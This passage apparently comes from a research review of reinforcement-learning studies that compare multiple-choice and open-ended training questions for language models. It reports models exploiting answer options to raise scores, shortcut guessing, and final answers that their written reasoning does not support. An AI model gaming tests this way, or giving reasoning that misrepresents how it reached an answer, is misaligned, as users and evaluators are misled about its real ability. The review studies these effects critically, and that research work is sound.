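*Beyond Distillation* presents the trained models' numbered steps as reasoning that emerged from the reward. The steps are weaker evidence than the scores, because instruction-tuned models often write in steps anyway. The scores don't show whether the models relied on the answer options, because all the tests were closed-ended, which the paper acknowledges as a limitation.

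Training on multiple-choice data doesn't always produce gains this large. Guo and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MedQA questions with their original options, and its MedQA score rose by only 3 points, from 59.1% to 62.1%, compared with AlphaMed's gain of 17 points. The two projects used different training settings and partly different data.

Smaller AlphaMed runs suggest that yes/no questions are less useful for training. Each run used 1,200 questions from one source, split evenly across six difficulty levels. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 50.8% across six tests before training. Training raised this to 59.0% with MedQA and 55.7% with PubMedQA's yes/no questions. Doubling the number of questions added almost a percentage point for MedQA and nothing for PubMedQA.

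In training on PubMedQA, the reward levelled off after about 20 steps, and the share of groups with both passes and failures fell quickly. The paper attributes this to uninformative questions. A program had generated the questions from research abstracts and set the labels by looking for negations, so the policy may have learned to spot the same cues. The small answer space could also have contributed, but the experiment can't separate its effect from that of poor labels. Even so, the yes/no run ended about 5 points above the starting model, which is hard to reconcile with a general shift toward guessing.

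### Why visible answers shorten the work

Models need less written reasoning when the prompt contains the possible answers. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked six models to answer without reasoning, then had a judge check whether the text before each answer contained an inferential step. Such steps were rarest on yes/no questions, more common on multiple-choice questions and most common on open-ended ones. When the researchers rewrote the same questions in different formats, the models more readily gave only an answer if the prompt supplied candidates.

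Strict instructions to give only the answer lowered accuracy on open-ended questions by about 15 points, averaged over five of the models, while accuracy on yes/no and multiple-choice questions stayed fairly stable. Lei and colleagues studied prompting, not training, so their results can't show that reinforcement learning creates a habit of answering without reasoning, but they do suggest why it might. A model that loses little accuracy by doing so also loses little reward, so even weak pressure toward brevity could shorten its responses.

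*Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes a training experiment that fits this explanation. A model receives several proposed solutions to a problem and produces one final answer. During reinforcement learning, response length dropped quickly at every model size, and the models often repeated the placeholder text from the format instructions where their reasoning should have been. A version trained to answer directly did only slightly worse. The prompt contained whole solutions, though, so the model had less left to work out than in an ordinary multiple-choice question.

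Reflection's warning about guess-based policies fits these results, as do the shorter responses that Guo and colleagues saw after training with weak distractors. But shorter responses can also be a reasonable adaptation to options that make a question easier. Researchers have to test a policy without the options to find out whether it has come to depend on them.

### Accuracy after the options are gone

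Liu and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that works with images and text, on multiple-choice questions from ViRL, a visual reasoning dataset. They trained each for up to ten passes over about 5,000 questions, using GRPO without a penalty for drifting from the original model. They then compared scores with and without the answer options, leaving out questions that made no sense without them.

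| Model and test | With options, before and after | Without options, before and after | Gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, MMMU | 46.6, 50.9 | 11.8, 11.6 | 34.8, 39.3 |
| 7B, MMMU | 51.6, 56.4 | 21.4, 17.1 | 30.2, 39.3 |
| 3B, MMLU-Pro | 39.5, 47.4 | 21.1, 20.4 | 18.4, 27.0 |
| 7B, MMLU-Pro | 53.4, 53.6 | 27.6, 27.0 | 25.8, 26.6 |

The gap can widen without a model losing ability. The 3-billion-parameter model's gap grew because its score with options rose while its score without them barely moved. It had learned something that helped only when it could see the options. The 7-billion-parameter model lost 4.3 points on MMMU without options, but that is about 17 of roughly 400 questions and could be chance. On MMLU-Pro, training hardly changed either of its scores.

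A second measurement, with questions that ReVeL had rewritten in open form, shows a more consistent loss.

| Rewritten test | 3B before | 3B after | 7B before | 7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMMA | 5.7 | 3.1 | 10.2 | 9.1 |
| MMMU | 23.3 | 22.0 | 31.9 | 25.3 |
| MME-RealWorld | 26.6 | 25.6 | 32.8 | 32.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 29.6 | 28.0 | 39.0 | 32.4 |
| Average | 21.3 | 19.7 | 28.5 | 24.7 |

All eight scores fell, although both models improved on the multiple-choice version of every test. The larger model's loss of 6.6 points on MMLU-Pro is about 66 of 1,000 questions, too many to be due to chance. Its gap on that test doubled from 10.1 to 20.4 points, whereas it had barely changed when the researchers only deleted the options.

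Format may partly explain the difference between the two measurements. About a fifth of the rewritten MMLU-Pro questions ask for a list of true/false judgements, and others ask for numbers in a set order. A policy trained for ten passes to output one letter might fail to follow such instructions even if it reasons as well as before. This would explain why the larger model lost much more on the rewritten MMLU-Pro questions than on those with deleted options. It explains the MMMU results less convincingly, because the model did worse on both versions.

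Adding ViRL's original open-ended questions to the training set eliminated the drop in the open-form average. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 47.8 with options, the same as after training on multiple choice alone, but its open-form average rose to 29.5, a point above the untrained model's. The smaller model's open-form average also ended slightly above its starting point, at 21.8. Whatever harmful habit the policy learns from multiple choice doesn't seem to spread far when it also trains on questions whose answers it has to produce itself.

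### Counting only answers with sound reasoning

The main evidence that answer-only rewards improve reasoning comes from mathematics. Researchers often measure a model by Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts reaches the right answer. Reinforcement learning tends to raise Pass@1, but the model from before this training often catches up when both are given many attempts. Some researchers take this as a sign that the training adds no new reasoning ability.

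Wen and colleagues argue that lucky answers distort this comparison. A blind guesser on AIME problems would be right at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. They therefore propose CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. If D of G sampled rollouts meet that standard, then

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − (number of ways to choose K of the other G − D rollouts) / (number of ways to choose K of all G rollouts)

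If four of eight rollouts reach the right answer but only one of those four is well reasoned, Pass@2 is 79% and CoT-Pass@2 is 25%.

Wen and colleagues compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained on DAPO's integer-answer problems. A smaller model judged each chain of thought several times, and the researchers checked some of its judgments by hand. The base model caught up with the trained one on Pass@K as K grew, but the trained model kept a clear lead on CoT-Pass@K for every K up to 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The base model could not have memorized the 2025 problems, which appeared after its training data ended. The lead was less apparent on easier mathematics tests, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems and more free-form answers.

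They also repeated the training and tracked the share of correct answers that had sound reasoning. It rose steadily from the first steps on both easy and hard training questions, as the noise view predicts. But after 180 steps, when the policy answered most of the easy questions correctly every time, a substantial fraction of its responses to them still had flawed reasoning, which GRPO cannot correct once every rollout for a question passes.

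The judge may have biased the results, because it had to reject incomplete reasoning as well as wrong reasoning and so could fail a brief but sound solution from the base model. A more important limit for the dispute about guessing is that the training problems had integer answers and no multiple-choice options. The experiment shows that sound reasoning can become more common under answer-only rewards when lucky answers are fairly rare, but it doesn't show what happens when lucky answers earn most of the rewards.

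### Reasoning that the answer does not need

Results are less favourable on whether a model's reasoning agrees with its answer. In *Prioritizing the Best*, Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ViRL, about 45% of which is multiple choice. They had a judge compare the conclusion of each response's reasoning with its final answer. In one contradictory response, the reasoning arrived at −11, but the final answer was 10, which was correct.

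Average accuracy on five tests rose from 49.0% to 53.6%. The average share of responses that were both correct and supported by their reasoning barely changed, from 47.3% to 47.4%, so nearly the entire gain came from correct answers that the reasoning didn't support. That share peaked at about 51% between steps 20 and 30 and then fell. Between steps 60 and 140, the share of all responses whose reasoning didn't match the answer rose from 6% to 19%. These mismatches were more common in a 3-billion-parameter model than in the larger one, and they increased in both during training.

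Earlier work on visual reasoning, including GRPO-CARE, had reported the same side effect. Jia and colleagues did not compare training on multiple-choice questions with training on open-ended ones, so the answer options may not be the cause. Their results show only that a model's reasoning can become inconsistent with its answers when training rewards only the answers.

Tasks with hard-to-guess answers provide a stronger challenge to the link between reward and reasoning. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle and algorithmic problem, favouring tasks with many possible answers over yes/no ones. To test whether the model used its reasoning, they cut it off at successive points and measured how much the probability of the final answer changed. If the probability hardly changed,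 the model had settled on the answer before writing the reasoning. They also tested whether another model could recover the answer from the reasoning alone.

Training made the answer less dependent on the reasoning in 19 of the 40 tasks, and in 17 it made the answer harder to recover from the text. In one task, the model had to apply a series of operations to a matrix. It became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan. Guessing can't explain this, because a guess at a whole matrix would almost never be right. The model must have learned to do some of the computation without writing it down.

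Yu and colleagues confirmed this by training the model to answer directly, without reasoning. On tasks where both measures ended low, direct answering scored about 5 points higher on average than training with reasoning, but it scored 18 points lower on the other tasks. Both measures improved reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points.

These findings are compatible with those of Wen and colleagues, who measured whether the written reasoning was sound, not whether the answer depended on it. But these findings weaken the case for treating short or unused reasoning as a sign of guessing. When *Med-RLVR*'s model opened with "The correct answer is C", it may have been guessing, recalling a fact or making an inference that it didn't write out.

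Researchers also disagree about whether RLVR creates new reasoning or mainly selects among responses the model could already produce. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists evidence for both views, including gains on previously unsolved tasks and findings that training changes only 1% to 4% of tokens. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) supports the selection view, concluding that training changes a model's outputs without reshaping its internal representation of arithmetic errors. If training mainly selects, it can favour whichever responses earn more reward, which may be sound solutions in open-ended mathematics and shortcuts in multiple choice.

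### How far the habit extends

The evidence best supports the claim that small models trained only on multiple-choice questions come to rely on the options and may write less before answering. It doesn't show that they learn to guess at questions they could otherwise solve. The evidence that they lose accuracy without options comes from models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, tested on questions that mostly involve images, and part of the loss may be a failure to follow new answer formats.

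Larger models aren't clearly less affected. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL lost more open-form accuracy than the 3-billion-parameter one, perhaps because the smaller model had less accuracy to lose. Zhang and colleagues suspected that a larger model, or supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, would reduce early answers in medicine. AlphaMed had both and improved greatly, but its results can't show which mattered or whether the models would do as well without answer options.

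The mathematics results from the 32-billion-parameter model support the noise view, but that model differs from the medical and visual models in size and subject as well as in the format of its training questions. A better test would train models of several sizes on the same questions with and without options, then examine their mistakes on open-ended questions. If a model trained with options answered with a stray letter or a malformed list, those mistakes would come from the format. If it gave plausible answers that its reasoning didn't support, and did so more often than the model trained without options, that would be much better evidence that it had learned to guess.

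## Which treatment gives the better reasoner

Three research groups have compared models trained on multiple-choice questions with models trained on open-ended versions of similar material. Two conclude that open-ended questions train better models. The third favors multiple choice, provided the wrong options are tempting enough. None tested a change to the reward, so their evidence is mainly about whether to rewrite questions as open-ended or keep the options.

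### A gain of about one point

In *NEMOTRON-CROSSTHINK*, Akter and colleagues ran the simplest comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on a blend of six datasets covering mathematics, science, law and other subjects. About half the questions were multiple choice. For a second run, they deleted the options and dropped the questions that no longer made sense.

| Test | Mixed formats | All open-ended |
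|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 73.18 | 74.61 |
| MMLU-Pro | 54.81 | 54.36 |
| GPQA Diamond | 38.07 | 39.09 |
| SuperGPQA (285 graduate-level disciplines) | 26.54 | 29.16 |
| AGIEval (human examinations) | 59.99 | 59.30 |
| MATH-500 | 77.00 | 76.60 |
| AMC23 (40 competition problems) | 60.00 | 65.00 |
| Average | 55.66 | 56.87 |

The all-open run did better on only four of the seven tests. More than half of the average gain comes from AMC23, where the five-point gain amounts to two problems. Without that test, the average gain is 0.6 points.

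Other runs in the same paper suggest that even the full 1.21 points could be chance. One blend, meant to contain two general questions for every mathematics question, has almost the same composition as the mixed-format blend in the table. Each dataset's share differs by less than half a percentage point, and the multiple-choice questions keep their options. Yet it averaged 58.12, which is 2.46 points more than the mixed-format blend and 1.25 more than the all-open run. Akter and colleagues credit the balance of subjects, but the mixed-format blend had almost the same balance. Another blend, two thirds of it multiple choice, averaged 56.89, practically the same as the all-open run, which had no multiple choice.

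The experiment is more informative about whether a model trained without options will do badly on tests that have them. At least four of the seven tests show options, and the all-open run did better on three of those four.

Training on a varied blend of datasets probably helps a model answer in different formats. When Akter and colleagues trained on one dataset at a time, the model often did badly in formats it had not practised. Training only on MMLU's multiple-choice questions cut the model's MATH-500 score from 48.3% to 22.0%. Training only on synthetic open-ended mathematics cut its GPQA Diamond score from 31.8% to 18.7%, below the 25% expected from random guessing. A model that scores below chance has probably stopped giving usable letters, so its score is a poor measure of its reasoning.

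### Tests that match the training format

That sensitivity to format complicates the other two comparisons, because in each, some of the tests have the same format as the training questions that the researchers favour. Guo and colleagues compared training on five versions of medical examination questions. In the last version, a language model had replaced the distractors that the policy never chose. The scores are averages over five medical tests.

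| Training questions | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original options | 40.89% | 49.45% |
| Options deleted from every question | 40.83% | 50.46% |
| Options deleted, unsuitable questions dropped | 40.89% | 50.91% |
| Rewritten in open form by a language model | 40.36% | 50.49% |
| Options kept, distractors strengthened | 42.62% | 51.90% |

Strengthened distractors beat the best conversion by 1.73 points for Qwen2 and 0.99 for Llama. But four of the five tests are multiple choice, which favours models that have practised choosing from a list. Strengthened distractors lost to conversion only on the fifth test, PubMedQA, and only for Llama, which scored 77.6% with strengthened distractors and between 78.3% and 78.8% with the conversions. Guo and colleagues attribute this loss to the format of PubMedQA, which they treat as a short-answer test. But its answers are only "yes", "no"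 or "maybe", so none of the five tests has a large answer space.

Training with the original options did surprisingly poorly given this advantage. On the four multiple-choice tests alone, Llama averaged 42.4% after training with the original options and between 43.4% and 44.0% after training on the conversions. Qwen2 scored about the same either way. These results don't support keeping multiple-choice questions as they are, even for a developer who cares only about multiple-choice scores.

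The comparison also adapted difficulty to the policy only for the questions with distractors, because the distractor procedure picks the version of each question on which the policy scores lowest. The converted questions had no such adjustment. They also need a verifier that recognises "thiamine" as "vitamin B1", and any mistakes in grading would have hurt the open-ended runs. A fairer comparison would use open-ended questions chosen for the policy's weaknesses and graded by an accurate verifier.

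Liu and colleagues, who developed ReVeL, trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL on multiple-choice questions from ViRL, on rewritten versions of those questions, and on each of these sets combined with ViRL's own open-ended questions. They tested the models both with and without answer options. The table gives average scores over four benchmarks.

| Training questions | 3B, with options | 3B, open form | 7B, with options | 7B, open form |
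|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6 | 21.3 | 43.7 | 28.5 |
| Original multiple choice | 40.5 | 19.7 | 47.8 | 24.7 |
| Original multiple choice and ViRL's open questions | 41.8 | 21.8 | 47.8 | 29.5 |
| Rewritten questions | 40.7 | 28.0 | 46.8 | 34.0 |
| Rewritten questions and ViRL's open questions | 40.9 | 27.2 | 46.5 | 33.0 |

Training the 7-billion-parameter model on rewritten questions instead of the originals raised its open-form score by 9.3 points and lowered its score with options by 1.0. The smaller model's open-form score rose by 8.3 points, and its score with options did not fall.

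Some of the open-form gain must come from familiarity with the format, because the same pipeline rewrote the training questions and the tests. Both include unusual answer formats, such as comma-separated lists of true/false judgements. These lists make up half of the rewritten EMMA benchmark, where the smaller model scored 3.1 after training on multiple choice and 18.6 after training on rewritten questions. EMMA alone accounts for almost half of the smaller model's average gain.

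ViRL's own open-ended questions also require the policy to produce an answer, but they did not come from the pipeline. Adding them to the rewritten set slightly lowered the open-form score for both models. This suggests that practice in producing answers does not explain the whole gain, since more practice should then have raised the score or at least left it unchanged.

The multiple-choice scores are better evidence for rewriting, because training on rewritten questions gave no format advantage on those tests. The larger model improved from 43.7 to 46.8 on multiple-choice tests after training on rewritten questions, while training on multiple choice lowered its score on open-ended questions. Skills learned from open-ended questions seem to transfer to multiple choice more readily than the reverse. The all-open run by Akter and colleagues fits this pattern.

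### What scores with options hide

Two versions of the larger ReVeL model would have looked equal if tested only with answer options, but their open-form scores differed by almost five points.

In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) studied how much such scores depend on the options. They tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, giving the options with the question, only after the model had reasoned, or without the question. They measured exploitation as the part of a score above what open-ended ability and blind guessing explain, the same baseline that Liu and colleagues used for SimpleQA. A model that scores 60% on open-ended questions should reach 70% on four-option versions by guessing on the rest, so if it scores 90%, the exploitation is 20 points.

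Every model with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when it had the options before reasoning. A model could gain legitimately by working out a slightly wrong answer and picking the nearest option, but reasoning models did this in only about 23% of the cases where having the options turned a wrong answer into a right one. Some options revealed the answer even without the question, and Qwen3-32B scored 13 points above chance when the question was hidden.

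Grading errors may account for part of the gap of 30 to 40 points. Raman and colleagues graded open-ended answers with a program and kept only questions for which it accepted the reference answer, but the program could still reject a correct answer written in another form. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) used a model judge instead and found smaller but still large drops. On the same mathematics and engineering questions from SuperGPQA, OpenAI's o3 scored 69.1% with answer options and 57.2% without, and Qwen3-235B scored 69.3% and 53.7%.

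These results weaken the case for strengthened distractors. The medical gains that Guo and colleagues report could come from better medical reasoning or from better use of the options, and their tests can't separate the two. Using harder distractors in the tests wouldn't separate them either. Most models were less able to exploit MMLU-Pro's ten options than MMLU's four, but reasoning models still beat chance on MMLU-Pro when given only the options.

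The other problem is that the wrong option a model picks is often a misleading guide to the mistake it made, according to the ICML 2026 summary of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters*. Guo and colleagues rank distractors by how often the policy picks them, on the theory that popular distractors match its misconceptions. If the match is poor, flawed reasoning that leads to a popular distractor still goes unrewarded, but the update may not correct the misconception that the distractor appears to represent.

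### Training on answers that are hard to guess

Aggarwal and colleagues ran a larger test of whether open-ended training carries over to multiple choice. They trained four models with GRPO on the Principia Collection, a set of 248,748 synthetic problems in graduate-level mathematics and physics. The answers are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions, most of which are very hard to guess. The scores below are percentages before and after training, and the two SuperGPQA columns use the same questions.

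| Model | GPQA Diamond | SuperGPQA, with options | SuperGPQA, without options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 27.4, 39.7 | 20.4, 38.8 | 13.8, 28.3 |
| OctoThinker-8B-Long-Base | 11.7, 33.6 | 6.5, 33.5 | 3.8, 20.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 18.1, 43.6 | 20.5, 45.5 | 12.2, 33.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.7, 57.5 | 58.9, 63.8 | 41.8, 47.1 |

In this experiment, all four models improved in both formats without any multiple-choice training. The largest gains exaggerate the improvement in reasoning, because two of the models started below the 25% that random guessing would score on GPQA Diamond. They must often have failed to give a valid answer, so any training that taught them to finish properly would have raised their scores. Qwen3-4B provides the clearest evidence, because it could already reason at length. It gained 3.8 points on GPQA Diamond and about 5 points on SuperGPQA in each format.

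Complex answers don't seem to be necessary for this transfer. Qwen3-4B-Base scored between 44.6% and 46.1% on GPQA Diamond after training on DeepScaleR, a set of competition problems with mostly numerical answers. It scored slightly lower after training on the Principia Collection.

Aggarwal and colleagues also generated numerical and multiple-choice questions on the same subjects and trained on different mixtures. They report that leaving out the multiple-choice questions worked best. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing removal, but the questions in the three formats share only a subject, and the multiple-choice ones may have been easier or had weak distractors.

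The choice of verifier mattered much more than the format did in any of these comparisons. Training on the Principia Collection raised Qwen3-4B-Base's overall average from 13.3 to 31.8 when a strong model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged the answers. The average reached only 16.3 with a rule-based checker, and it fell to 9.5 with a small model trained specifically to compare answers, although that model had agreed with human graders on 83% of a set of difficult cases. Training on DeepScaleR, which has simpler answers, produced averages between 28.7 and 30.5 with the same three verifiers. A developer who can't build a good verifier could therefore lose far more by rewriting questions than the one or two points that separated the formats in the medical comparison.

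### When random rewards also raise scores

A rise in test scores does not prove that the rewards taught the model anything. According to *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), Shao and colleagues first showed this in *Spurious Rewards* (2025), where models such as Qwen2.5-Math improved substantially with random or incorrect rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes three of these rewards. One is a coin flip that ignores the answer, another rewards only wrong answers, and the third rewards agreement with a wrong answer that the model gives most often.

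A coin-flip reward accepts good and bad responses equally often, so J is zero. In Rad and colleagues' analysis, learning then has no direction, so any improvement must come from something the model already had or from a side effect of the update.

Researchers have proposed both kinds of explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* points to contamination, meaning that the test problems were in the model's earlier training data and reinforcement learning helped it recall the answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that updates from random rewards mainly change the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens. The paper's training data do not appear in the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math, so overlap is an unlikely explanation for its own results.

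Either mechanism could distort a comparison of formats. If a Qwen model improves by ten points whatever the reward, two treatments can look almost equally good even though one gives a much better signal. Akter et al. and Liu et al. tested formats only on Qwen2.5 models. Guo et al. used Llama and the older Qwen2, which they chose because they were concerned about contamination in Qwen2.5. Conversion beat the original options by about a point for Llama but not at all for Qwen2, so a result from one model family is a weak basis for a general rule.

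### An experiment that could decide

A decisive experiment would begin with questions that make sense both with and without options and whose open-ended answers a program can check reliably. This would keep verifier errors from favouring multiple choice. It would then train copies of the same model on:

- the questions with their original options;
- the same questions with strengthened distractors;
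- the same questions in open form;
- other open-ended questions of similar subject and difficulty, to represent removal;
- the original multiple-choice questions, with a judge that withholds reward for flawed reasoning;
- the original multiple-choice questions, with random rewards.

The run with random rewards would show how much of the improvement occurs without any information about the answers. The results would not apply to questions that make no sense without their options, such as those asking which of several statements is true.

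A fair comparison would give each treatment the same total computing time, including preparation and grading. Runs with the same number of rollouts would still differ in computing time, because open-ended questions may lead to longer responses, a judge takes time to run, and strengthening the distractors takes time before training begins.

Each trained model would then answer the same new questions with and without options, as well as open-ended questions that people wrote independently of any rewriting pipeline. Another version of the test would show the options only after the model had finished reasoning. Raman and colleagues found that multiple-choice scores were still a good guide to open-ended performance when options were delayed in this way. The open-ended scores should count most, because people seldom ask a model to pick from a list. Such requests made up 7.2% of the tasks in a study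 of real conversations that Raman and colleagues cite.

The tests would need many questions. If 20% of a test's n questions are ones that only one of the two models gets right, the standard error of the difference in their scores is about √(0.2 / n). With 2,000 questions it is 1 percentage point, so a gap of 2 points would be fairly convincing. With the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond it is 3.2 points, which is larger than most of the effects in dispute.

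Repeated training runs also matter. The two nearly identical blends tested by Akter and colleagues differed by 2.46 points, which suggests a standard deviation of roughly 1.7 points between runs, though this is a crude estimate from a single pair. If it is right, confirming a difference of 1.2 points would take about 17 runs of each treatment, and confirming a difference of 3 points would take about three.

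The models should come from several families and include some much larger than those in the existing comparisons. Guo and colleagues compared conversion with distractors only in models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and their 14-billion-parameter experiment compared only original and strengthened options. Size could change the result in either direction. A stronger model solves more questions validly, so a smaller share of its rewards comes from luck and the format may matter less. But the large models that Raman and colleagues tested gained a great deal from seeing the options, so a stronger model may also find more shortcuts in the options.

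If each treatment did better only on tests in its own format, developers would have reason to mix formats. If open-ended training did better on tests without options and equally well on tests with them, rewriting questions as open-ended would be the better choice wherever answers are easy to check. If training with stronger distractors did as well as open-ended training on tests without options, developers in medicine and law could keep the multiple-choice format and wouldn't need to build a verifier for free-form answers.
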